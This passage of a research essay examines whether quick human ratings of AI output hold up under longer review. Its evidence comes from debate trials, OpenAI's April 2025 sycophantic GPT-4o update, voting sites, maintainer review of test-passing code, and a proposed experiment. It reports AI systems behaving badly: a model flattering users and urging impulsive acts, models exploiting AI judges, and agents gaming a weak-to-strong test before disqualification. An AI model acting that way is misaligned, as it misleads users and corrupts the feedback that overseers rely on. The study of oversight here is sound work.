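| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | No limit | Excerpts only | 84% | 74%, consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | No limit | Excerpts only | 78% | 80%, consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | Not fixed; 900-word transcripts | Excerpts only | 88% | 78%, consultancy |
| Rahman and colleagues | About 11 minutes | Cited sources only | 70% | 60%, consultancy |

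Time is probably not the main explanation. In pilot rounds of the one-turn trial, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds made very little difference, and the extra seconds helped most when there were no arguments to read. Most workers in the main trial answered in under the 90 seconds allowed. The five-minute limit in the second trial was also generous, since good judges in its pilot had typically needed only a minute or two for each stage. Khan's 900-word transcripts take about four minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so they would have fit within that limit. Michael's judges had all the time they wanted with GPT-4 and gained nothing from debate.

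The comparison in the last column matters more. The first two trials compared debate with a judge who could search the whole story and had useful quotations from both sides, while the others compared it with a judge who relied on a single adviser who was wrong half of the time. Michael and colleagues list further differences from the short trials, including their judges' freedom to ask questions and the pressure on debaters who never knew whether another round was coming. Rounds and questions take time, so a very strict limit would rule them out. But that doesn't mean the judges in the short trials would have done better with another ten minutes.

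The first two trials better match the situation of hurried raters, who can usually look at the source but don't have time to read it. The later trials are closer to what raters face when the work they are assessing is beyond them. Nobody has run the same debates with the same judges under both short and long time limits.

### An adviser who is usually right

Consultancy is an unrealistically weak baseline because the model is assigned the wrong answer to argue for half of the time, and real chatbots aren't wrong that often. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model that argued for its own answer.

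Rahman's results show why this is hard. In the consultancy sessions, people were right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they reacted the same way to a consultant that was right three times in four, as GPT-4 was in Recchia's experiment, their accuracy would be about 72%, slightly better than the 70% they reached with debate. They would be right 75% of the time if they always believed the consultant.

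If the judgments will be used to train a model, however, the relevant measure is how often people accept wrong answers, not average accuracy, because training rewards the wrong answers they accept. When a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, people accepted it 63% of the time, whereas in debates they chose the wrong answer 30% of the time. A method that does no better on average could still make deception much less successful. It would also need to keep that advantage after a model had trained against it, which has not been tested with human judges.

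### Critiques and pointers

A critique is a simpler aid than a debate. An AI lists what it thinks is wrong with an answer, and the rater decides whether the complaints are fair. In the 2022 work by Saunders and others, the AI criticises its own output. The rater may be unable to tell a good complaint from a bad one. A second AI can then criticise the critique, but this turns the process back into a debate.

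Much of debate's benefit may come from hearing the case for the other answer at all, rather than from rebuttal. Arnesen and colleagues showed their AI judge separate cases for both answers, written by advocates who never saw each other's arguments, and this closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate. In Kenton and colleagues' maths experiment, described earlier, a critic helped a weak AI judge train a better model, but only after the researchers limited the length of its critiques. Keeping critiques short would matter even more for a person with one minute to judge.

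The research questions in Recchia's experiment were a kind of indirect critique, meant to lead people to the weak points of GPT-4's answer. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions, and only 55% of those it had marked as high priority, would point a non-expert in a useful direction. People who worked through the list conscientiously spent much of their 20 minutes on unhelpful suggestions. A better model would presumably write better research questions, but a model that is wrong about an answer may often be wrong about where to look for the mistake.

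Quotations have the best record so far. In the 90-second trial, clicking on a quotation took the worker to the right place in the story. The quotations made judgments somewhat more accurate and cut the median time from 69 seconds to 54, which would give a developer about 28% more judgments for the same wages. Bowman's participants used the assistant's quotations in much the same way. People can check a quotation in seconds without trusting whoever supplied it, although the choice of quotations can still mislead.

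Speed alone is a doubtful benefit, because raters can work faster by accepting whatever the AI says. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were in decision tasks, such as rating, while people creating content tended to gain. Trials of rating aids should therefore report how often raters accept wrong answers and whether they do better than a rater who always agrees with the AI.

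### Sending the right answers to slow review

If most quick judgments are correct, reviewing every answer slowly wastes most of the reviewers' time. A developer could use an easily obtained signal to identify doubtful answers and send only those to judges who have more time.

The rater's own uncertainty is the easiest signal to collect of which answers need careful review, but it is a weak one. In Bowman's experiment, the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 89 of the 100 reading questions, and 88% of those answers were right. That leaves about 11 mistakes among the confident answers and three among the other 11. Sending those other 11 to careful readers would have caught only three of the roughly 14 mistakes, about twice as many as choosing 11 at random.

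Encouraging people to admit doubt doesn't necessarily help much either. In the two-turn debate trial, the researchers changed the scoring so that judges should abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, up from 60%. Among judges who saw only the story and quotations, abstentions on the first judgment rose from 8% to 23%, but accuracy on the remaining answers rose only from 81% to 82%. Among judges who had also read arguments, accuracy rose from 78% to 82%, so their additional abstentions were more often on questions they would have got wrong.

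Lie detectors could give a signal that doesn't depend on the rater. These programs check a model's internal activity for signs that it is stating something it represents as false. A detector can score every answer with very little computation, but it is trained on examples and may fail on answers that differ from them. A related method failed this way on programs written by the RLHF-trained model in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A detector also can't be expected to catch honest mistakes, because nothing in the model marks those answers as false.

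Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a developer can do only 100 slow reviews. Reviewing answers at random would catch ten of the wrong ones on average. If a detector flags 80 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones, reviewing 100 of those 125 would catch 64 on average. If the model then changes and the detector flags 20 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones, reviewing 100 of those 110 would catch about 18.

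The developer would see fewer mistakes among the flagged answers, which could mean either that the detector is failing or that the model has improved. To find out which, the developer would need to review some unflagged answers slowly. In this example, 200 such reviews, spread over several batches, would find about five mistakes if the detector were working and 18 if it weren't.

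## Evidence from products in use and from work checked later

Outside experiments, people sometimes review AI output again after a quick first judgment. OpenAI withdrew an update that its users had seemed to like, and programmers reject AI-written code that has passed every test. These cases come from real products and work, but the second judgment usually differs from the first in other ways besides the time spent on it.

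### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

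OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't disclose the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from the ratings.

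Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, although none of the tests that decided releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and usage with other people's, the users who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking with each new model, said it felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

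OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This is close to saying that it had trained on J_s and neglected J_t. But the episode doesn't isolate the effect of time. A thumbs-up rates one answer, while the staff who reversed the decision could look at two days of early usage from a product with 500 million weekly users. The staff were also different people from the users and had a different standard, since OpenAI's written principles for its models discourage sycophancy. The company published nothing on whether the users who had liked the flattering answers later changed their minds, and many of them may not have.

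The testers' warning didn't come from a long analysis either. They had a feeling they couldn't fully explain, but they had seen much more of the model than a typical rater. A user who rates one agreeable answer can't know whether the model would have agreed just as warmly with the opposite opinion, and spending another hour on that answer wouldn't help much. Someone who talks with the model all afternoon may find out.

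OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It started adding tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception or personality, even if the A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some versions early. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when collecting feedback, but it didn't list this among the changes in its longer account, published on 2 May. It didn't explain in either one how it would measure long-term satisfaction. Most of the announced changes involve adding judges rather than asking the same users again later.

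### Votes between two anonymous answers

Chatbot Arena is the best-known public site that ranks models by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers. One of Wen and colleagues' reward models was trained on its votes. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 people by January 2024, nine months after it opened.

No site seems to have published how long its voters take, but the length of the answers gives some idea of how long they would need. On compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government, the median answer is 691 tokens long (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, *What Wins a Vote?*, 2026). Reading two such answers in full would take very roughly four minutes, without checking anything. The site's designers acknowledge in *compar:IA* (2026) that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone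 or formatting instead.

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that careless votes are hard to filter out because they often look just like votes between two answers that are about equally good, where even a careful person's choice is fairly arbitrary. It suggests asking voters for their reasons, which would at least slow them down.

Zilinskas and colleagues studied 137,293 votes that picked a winner. They added terms for differences in presentation to the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how each feature related to winning, after accounting for which models wrote the answers. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, compared with 17% for vocabulary variety and 8% for length. These effects are modest. With 11% higher odds, the answer with more bold text would win an otherwise even contest 52.6% of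 the time.

Length appears to matter more when researchers don't control for the formatting and vocabulary that tend to come with it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which also used compar:IA data, estimates that doubling an answer's length raises its chance of winning by about ten percentage points. Longer answers may also be more complete, so this doesn't show that length misled anyone. In Zilinskas and colleagues' analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among short answers, compared with 6% among long ones.

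The site doesn't let anyone vote again after thinking longer, but some people exchange several messages with the two models before voting. In these votes, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 3% higher odds of winning, compared with 16% when people voted after a single exchange. The associations with length and vocabulary were only slightly weaker. Perhaps formatting impresses people less once they have spent some time with a model. However, users decide whether to continue, and those who do may have had different questions or been more careful from the start. They also have more of each model's writing to judge by, as OpenAI's expert testers did.

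### Whether correcting for style helps

compar:IA now adjusts its public ranking for length and formatting by default. The adjustment can be dramatic. On 27 July 2026, it moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and a model from the French company Mistral from 2nd to 28th. Anyone who expected GPT-5.3 to lead would find the adjusted ranking more believable.

Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against evidence that doesn't depend on votes. They compared their versions of the ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model capability, for the 38 models that appeared in both. These did not include GPT-5.3 or the Mistral model. The rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw votes, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after adjusting for length and language as well. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 could easily be chance, so it doesn't show whether adjusting for formatting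 helped or hurt. The correlation may be lower after adjustment because better models also organise their answers better, so removing the influence of style removes some real information about quality.

The quick verdicts held up fairly well in this comparison. Each model gets hundreds or thousands of votes, enough for random mistakes to largely cancel out. However, the votes were compared with capability tests, which are quite different from a slow vote. The tests pose mostly technical problems, whereas visitors to compar:IA ask about whatever they like, including law, cooking and their careers.

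A ranking can also describe existing models accurately but become unreliable once developers train for it. In April 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators said, in a statement reproduced on software developer Simon Willison's weblog, that Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 model "customized … to optimize for human preference" without making this clear enough. The operators changed their rules for developers, publicly released more than 2,000 of the contests, and said they would add Meta's publicly available version of the model. The public could then compare the answers that had won votes with those from the version people would actually use.

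### The same answer shown in two ways

A cost-saving measure at compar:IA produced an unusually clean test of whether votes reflect the text alone. From March 2026, when a visitor asked a question that a model had recently answered, the site chose at random whether to reuse the stored answer or generate a new one. New answers appeared piece by piece as the model wrote them, typically over 4.3 seconds. The designers meant stored answers to appear gradually too, but because of a software fault they typically appeared in full within 0.3 seconds.

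Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when they appeared gradually and when they appeared all at once. The gradual versions won 57% of the time and the instant versions 29%. Voters were also 23 percentage points less likely to call the instant versions complete, 12 points more likely to call them superficial, and 7 points more likely to call them incorrect.

The comparison of identical texts wasn't random, but comparing answers to the same question under the random draw gave almost the same penalty, 26 points. Many of the questions were simple and common, such as what the capital of France is. Stored answers could also be out of date, but excluding date-dependent questions reduced the penalty only to 25 points.

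Chen and colleagues can't tell why this happened. People may give a machine credit for work they can watch, or they may find text easier to follow when it appears gradually, and skim it when it appears all at once. Lack of time is an unlikely explanation, since the instant answer was ready to read while the other was still appearing. Contrast between the two answers doesn't fully explain the penalty either, because when both appeared all at once, each still received fewer thumbs-up than usual.

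Nobody asked these voters to judge again after an hour. The penalty would probably disappear under a careful check, since a reader who compared both versions line by line would find the same facts in each. If so, users' quick judgments of an answer's accuracy depend partly on something other than the answer. Hired raters usually compare two answers that appear at the same time, so this effect would mostly cancel out for them. But it could distort a reward signal built from votes or thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a live product that stores some of its answers.

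### Research ideas before and after the experiments

In an experiment by Si and colleagues, AI-written research ideas lost their lead once researchers had carried them out. It is one of the few experiments in which the second evaluation required a great deal of work. Each project took a researcher about 100 hours, but reviewers then spent a median of only 45 minutes on each review of the finished work. Nearly all of the extra time therefore went into seeing how the ideas turned out in practice, and little into thinking harder about them.

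The table gives average scores out of ten before and after the projects, along with the correlation between each idea's two scores.

| Score | Human ideas | Correlation | AI ideas | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 to 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78 to 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 to 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65 to 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 to 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00 to 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60 to 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38 to 3.41 | −0.09 |

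On the first three measures, reviewers' early scores for the human ideas were almost exactly right on average, but the correlations suggest that reviewers could hardly tell which of these ideas would do well. A developer who used the scores to choose between them would have gained very little. This evidence is weak because there were only 19 human ideas, and the true correlation for effectiveness could be as high as about 0.47. The correlation of −0.32 for excitement about the AI ideas could also be due to chance.

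The first reviewers read a proposal and had to guess whether the method would work. Some wrote that the idea would deserve publication if the experiments succeeded. The later reviewers could see whether the experiments had succeeded. They also noticed weaknesses that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements. In principle, a reviewer could have spotted some of these weaknesses by thinking longer about the proposal, but it contained no results to assess.

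The researchers also made about three small changes to each idea, all to details of the experiments. A reviewer had been impressed by one AI proposal's plan to have native speakers judge the results. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped planned human evaluations in this way from six AI ideas and no human ones. When Si and colleagues left these six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' did.

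All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of research. A newer paper, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), instead examines whether AI ideas as a group are distributed like the ideas in published papers. Repeating the original experiment with current models would be expensive. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, researchers' fees for the 43 projects came to about $114,000, not counting computing and reviews. Si and colleagues suggest training models on the results of past projects to predict how a new idea will turn out, which is another version of predicting slow judgments.

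### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests are the fastest method in regular use for judging AI output. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an AI agent a real problem from an open-source software project and runs tests on the agent's solution. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether the projects' maintainers would accept the solutions that pass the tests.

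Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Most of these solutions had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 solutions that people had written and the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them which solutions came from AI. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human solutions, but only about a third to a half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests.

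Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, even though their projects had already accepted all of them. Reversals are therefore common even when careful experts give both verdicts and no AI is involved. To account for this, METR divides the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower on average when judged by maintainers than by tests. Without the adjustment, the gap would be 35 points.

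The gap looks even larger when measured by the difficulty of the tasks a model can do. When tests judged the work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 50 minutes, but this fell to about 8 minutes when maintainers judged it. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate how difficult a task the model can do, but the exact figures are uncertain because the benchmark contains too few very short and very long tasks.

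Testing differs from maintainer review in what it covers as well as in how long it takes. Tests check what a program does in particular cases, while maintainers also care whether other people can read and change it. Some AI solutions passed the tests but failed to fix the problem or broke something else, and others worked but were badly written. The AI models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a maintainer's objections and try again. METR thinks better instructions to the models would probably solve many of the problems.

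The maintainers also worked under somewhat artificial conditions, reviewing old problems without the automatic checks they would normally have. METR tested whether seeing several solutions to the same problem made the maintainers stricter or more lenient, and found no sign of either.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describe a fault that tests of a program's output can't find. One task was to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output is the same either way, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there. An experienced maintainer can predict this in a minute or two.

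Their benchmark, FrontierCode, is meant to make maintainers' judgment reusable. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, partly to write down what would make them accept or reject a solution. Software and AI judges then apply these criteria to every attempt, so the slow judgment is needed only once per task. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 100 main tasks, 34%. That figure is already dated, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has moved to version 2.0. Cognition reports far fewer wrong verdicts than an older benchmark gives, but it measured this on solutions from models that presumably hadn't trained against the criteria. The experiments with AI judges suggest that a model trained for long enough against the AI-judged criteria might learn to exploit them.

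Rejected code may still be useful. Maintainers judged that many of the human solutions they rejected were nearly ready, and a programmer may save time by finishing an AI's attempt. METR reported in February 2026 that recent models seemed to speed up experienced developers, whereas the models of early 2025 had slowed them down.

Quick rejections held up better than quick approvals. The maintainers reviewed 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where a valid solution had failed. METR didn't choose these solutions at random, and OpenAI has warned that tests in such benchmarks can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular solution. Still, a developer with limited maintainer hours would probably do best to spend most of them on code that has passed.

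## How to measure generalisation across deliberation times

None of the experiments described so far trained models on human judgments made under different time limits and then had people judge the results under each limit. Evans and colleagues came closest in how they collected judgments, using three time limits, but their slow judgments were too similar to the fast ones, and they did not train a policy on any of them.

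A direct test would start with one policy and a large set of requests. The policy writes two answers to each request, and researchers randomly assign raters to compare them in 1, 10 or 60 minutes. The judgments from each time limit train a separate reward model, which then trains its own copy of the policy. Everything else stays the same, including how far each copy may move from the starting policy. Judges who took no part in the training and don't know which policy wrote an answer then get 1, 10 or 60 minutes to approve or reject every policy's answers to new requests.

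The requests should be ones where evaluators can notice more with extra time, such as summaries of long reports. A pilot on the untrained policy's answers would show whether one-minute and one-hour verdicts differ enough to be worth studying. The policies and reward models also need the full reports, because missing text made the best-known earlier experiment hard to interpret. Researchers should save copies of each policy at several points in training, because approval after an hour's review may rise and then fall, and comparing only the final copies could miss this.

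### Three measures from one table

The following approval rates are invented.

| Policy | Judged in 1 minute | Judged in 10 minutes | Judged in 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Trained on 1-minute judgments | 75% | 60% | 48% |
| Trained on 10-minute judgments | 70% | 66% | 55% |
| Trained on 60-minute judgments | 66% | 64% | 60% |

A developer who looked only at the first column would choose the policy trained on one-minute judgments, which does worst of the three trained policies after an hour's review. It still does better than the untrained policy. Its training raised slow approval by 8 points, while training on hour-long judgments raised it by 20, so

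share of the possible gain recovered = (48 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.4

This number measures how much of the benefit of slow feedback a developer can get from cheaper, fast feedback. It is negative if fast training lowers slow approval, and unreliable if slow training barely helps, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Another measure compares two gains of the same policy. One-minute approval rose from 50% to 75%, so

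share of the fast gain carried over = (48 − 40) / (75 − 50) = 0.32

About a third of the improvement that fast judges saw remained after an hour of deliberation. A developer could calculate this ratio for an existing product, because it doesn't require a policy trained on slow judgments. For the policy trained on hour-long judgments, the ratio would be 20/16, or 1.25, so quick judgments understate that policy's improvement.

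The third measure is the change in the reversal rate. Suppose one-minute judges approve 50 of 100 answers from the untrained policy, and hour-long judges reject 15 of those 50, a reversal rate of 30%. For the policy trained on one-minute judgments, one-minute judges approve 75 answers and hour-long judges reject 30 of them, a reversal rate of 40%. The reversal rate has risen by 10 percentage points.

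Some of those reversals would have happened without any extra time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' responses often express no real preference, and that consistency helps to show how strong the signal is. The experiment therefore needs a second one-minute verdict on the same answers. If the second verdict reverses 20% of approvals for the untrained policy and 12% for the trained one, the hour's review adds 10 points of reversals for the untrained policy and 28 for the trained one. That is a deterioration of 18 points, whereas the plain reversal rate rises by only 10.

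### How many slow reviews the test needs

Suppose that the true hour-long approval rates are 48% and 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = 7.85 × (0.48 × 0.52 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.48)² = 267

reviews of each policy, where 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Detecting the smaller difference between 40% and 48%, and thus showing that fast training helped at all, takes about 600.

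A first experiment could probably show which kind of training is better, but not how much of the gain fast feedback recovers. With 267 hour-long reviews of each policy, the 95% confidence interval around a recovered share of 0.4 would run from about 0.03 to 0.77. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would take about 3,600 reviews of each policy.

These figures assume every review is independent. If each judge reviews 21 answers and verdicts by the same judge have a correlation of 0.05, the required number can double. Most of this problem disappears if each judge reviews equally many answers from every policy, because a strict judge lowers every policy's score by about the same amount. Giving every policy the same requests also helps, because some requests are easier to answer well than others.

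*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines AI verdicts on every item with human verdicts on an adaptively chosen subset, to reduce the number of human reviews needed. In a test on Chatbot Arena data, the method needed about 1,970 human labels to estimate how often an AI judge agreed with people, to within an interval 0.07 wide. The rival methods couldn't reach that width within the budget. However, the interval has to stay valid whenever the researchers decide to stop, which is a demanding requirement. If the sample size is fixed in advance, a plain random sample of at most 784 human labels gives an ordinary 95% interval of the same width without AI judges. The method is useful mainly to researchers who want to monitor results as they arrive and stop early.

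The format of the review can also save time. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared two ways of judging legal work whose quality had been deliberately varied. Choosing between two pieces recovered the intended order better than scoring them against an expert's written criteria, and it took less time. The advantage was similar for annotators who spent more time and those who spent less. Slow judges could therefore compare two policies' answers and then approve or reject each one, since a comparison alone doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable. *JudgmentBench* also included 300 comparisons that reversed which piece was longer, to check whether people were just rewarding length. The same check would be sensible here because trained policies may write longer answers.

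### Equal hours or equal numbers

Slow raters produce much less data, so a fair comparison depends on what researchers hold constant.

| Time per judgment | Judgments from 600 hours | Hours needed for 600 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 36,000 | 10 |
| 10 minutes | 3,600 | 100 |
| 60 minutes | 600 | 600 |

The experiment can compare fast and slow judgments in equal numbers, which shows whether a slow judgment teaches the policy more, or in equal hours, which shows which kind a developer should buy. Hour-long judgments could do better when the numbers are equal but worse when the hours are equal. AISI's open question about time for reflection concerns the equal-hours comparison. Running both comparisons takes little extra rater time, because researchers can draw the 600 fast judgments needed for equal numbers at random from the 36,000 needed for equal hours.

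Existing theory gives a rough idea of how much 60 times as much data would help. Under the square-root-of-logarithm rule that Aouad and colleagues found, going from 600 to 36,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only 28%. If the 8-point gain in the invented example came from 600 one-minute judgments, 36,000 would raise it to about 10 points, or about 13 if the gain grows with the logarithm itself. Both are well below the 20 points from hour-long judgments.

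In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned hardly anything, so 600 careful judgments might be too few to be useful. Starting from an existing reward model may lower that threshold, but it would be safer to spend 2,400 hours on each of the three lengths of judgment, for a total of 7,200 hours of training data. The experiment would have six policies: the untrained one, three trained with equal hours, and two trained on equal numbers of the faster judgments. Reviewing each policy 267 times at all three lengths would take about 1,900 hours. At $15 an hour, wages would total roughly $136,000, somewhat more than the researchers' fees in Si and colleagues' experiment, and specialist judges would cost more.

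Researchers could also get more data from each slow judgment. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, each passage that annotators marked as disliked yielded an additional training pair, so one annotation produced about 10.4 pairs on average instead of one, for little extra time. At that rate, 600 hour-long judgments would yield over 6,000 pairs. Pairs from the same two answers overlap, so they carry less information than 6,000 separate comparisons. Still, someone who has spent an hour on an answer probably knows which sentences are wrong, so recording only the final choice seems wasteful.

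### What response times can add

Recording how long each choice took might also make fast judgments more informative. The idea comes from the drift-diffusion model, a standard account in psychology of how people choose between two options. A rater gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold in favour of one answer. On average, the evidence moves towards the answer the rater values more, at a speed v equal to the difference in value. With the threshold set to 1,

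chance of choosing the preferred answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v))

average decision time = tanh(v) / v

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as v grows. Apart from the factor of 2, the first line is the Bradley–Terry formula used in ordinary RLHF.

When a preference is strong, choices alone reveal little about how strong it is. If the preference strength v is 2, the rater picks the preferred answer 98.2% of the time, and if v is 4, 99.97% of the time. Researchers would need many repeated choices to tell these cases apart, but the average decision time falls by almost half, from 0.48 to 0.25. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses the fact that v equals the average choice (counted as +1 or −1) divided by the average time. This method learned simulated preferences much more accurately than a method that used only choices. One test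 used real pictures from a dataset of about 500,000, but the researchers generated both the choices and the times from the drift-diffusion model. The results show what response times could add if people behaved as the model assumes.

Response times could also help when raters disagree. Suppose three-quarters of raters slightly prefer answer A (v = 0.5) and the rest strongly prefer B (v = 2.5 in B's favour). A wins 55% of the votes, yet the average strength of preference favours B by 0.25. The minority decides more than twice as fast, and Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this difference in speed to recover the true average. They prove that their estimate converges to that average even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. In tests on simulated data and on real choices between amounts of money paid at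 different times, estimates from choices alone stayed biased however much data they used. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows theoretically that a reward model can't in general adapt to new kinds of raters from examples of their choices alone, but can if it is also given their response times.

In *ResponseRank*, a reward model trained with simulated response times matched the standard method using 61–83% of the data, but the real response times, from the MultiPref dataset, were the weak signal described earlier. MultiPref's annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which may have obscured how long they took to decide. Reading time is another obstacle, because annotators can spend minutes reading two long answers and only seconds choosing between them.

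A more basic limitation of the drift-diffusion model is that hurrying only lowers a rater's threshold, which makes choices less reliable but never reverses the preference. If halving the threshold lowers the chance of picking the better answer from 88% to 73%, enough hurried ratings will still identify that answer. The model can't describe a rater who likes an answer after a minute and then finds after half an hour that its quotations are invented. If such an answer wins quickly, a method that treats fast choices as strong preferences will make the mistake worse.

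Echenique and colleagues say that standard datasets of preferences between AI answers don't yet record response times. MultiPref shows that recording them is possible. Response times would be useful in the proposed experiment even without any of these methods, because they show how much of the allowed hour people used.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Research on weak-to-strong generalisation asks a similar question about ability instead of time. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong OpenAI models on labels from much weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They defined

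performance gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 70% after training on the weak model's labels but would have scored 80% with correct labels, the result is 0.5. A result of zero means that the strong model does no better than the weak one. The recovered share in the approval example has the same form but is measured from the untrained policy, so zero there means that training brought no improvement.

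The closest equivalent would use reward models alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one-minute judges agree with hour-long verdicts on 65% of comparisons, a reward model trained on the one-minute judgments agrees on 69%, and one trained on hour-long judgments agrees on 75%. The gap recovered is 4 of 10 points, or 0.4, and researchers can measure it without training any policies. This would be a sensible first stage, but it couldn't replace the full experiment, because in Liu and colleagues' experiments agreement on ordinary answers poorly predicted what happened once a policy trained against the judge.

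In Burns and colleagues' tests, strong models trained on labels from weaker models usually did better than those weaker models. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a model at roughly the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted its teacher's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy on this task also rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes. A developer who trains on fast judgments could use a small set of slow judgments to see when accuracy starts to fall.

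More recent results are much better. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 search for better training methods. On preferences between chatbot answers, with small open models as teacher and student, two human researchers had recovered 0.23 of the gap after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents recovered 0.97 after another five days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. When Anthropic tried one leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 in its production system, performance improved by only half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic suspects the trial was too simple to show what the method could do.

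These results show that a capable model can sometimes correct most of the errors in its training labels, but there are two reasons for caution about applying them to hurried people. First, the agents could check their ideas against the correct labels as often as they liked, whereas every check in the deliberation experiment would need slow verdicts that take an hour each. Second, some agents gamed the test, for example by ignoring the teacher and choosing the most common answer to each maths problem, and the researchers disqualified these entries. Anyone who tunes a method against slow verdicts should keep a separate set of verdicts for the final test.

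Hurried raters may also make different kinds of errors from weak model supervisors. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their weak supervisors' mistakes, but they warn that people's mistakes may be easier to copy, because future models will have learned a great deal about human behaviour. A hurried rater's preference for confident answers is a simple pattern that a strong model could learn from relatively few examples.

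### Easy-to-hard generalisation

A developer might collect fast judgments only where a minute is enough to judge correctly, such as on short factual answers, and hope that the policy also improves on requests that need an hour's review. The labels would then be correct, but training on easy cases might not carry over to hard ones. An additional condition in the experiment could test this, and it would take little compute to train.

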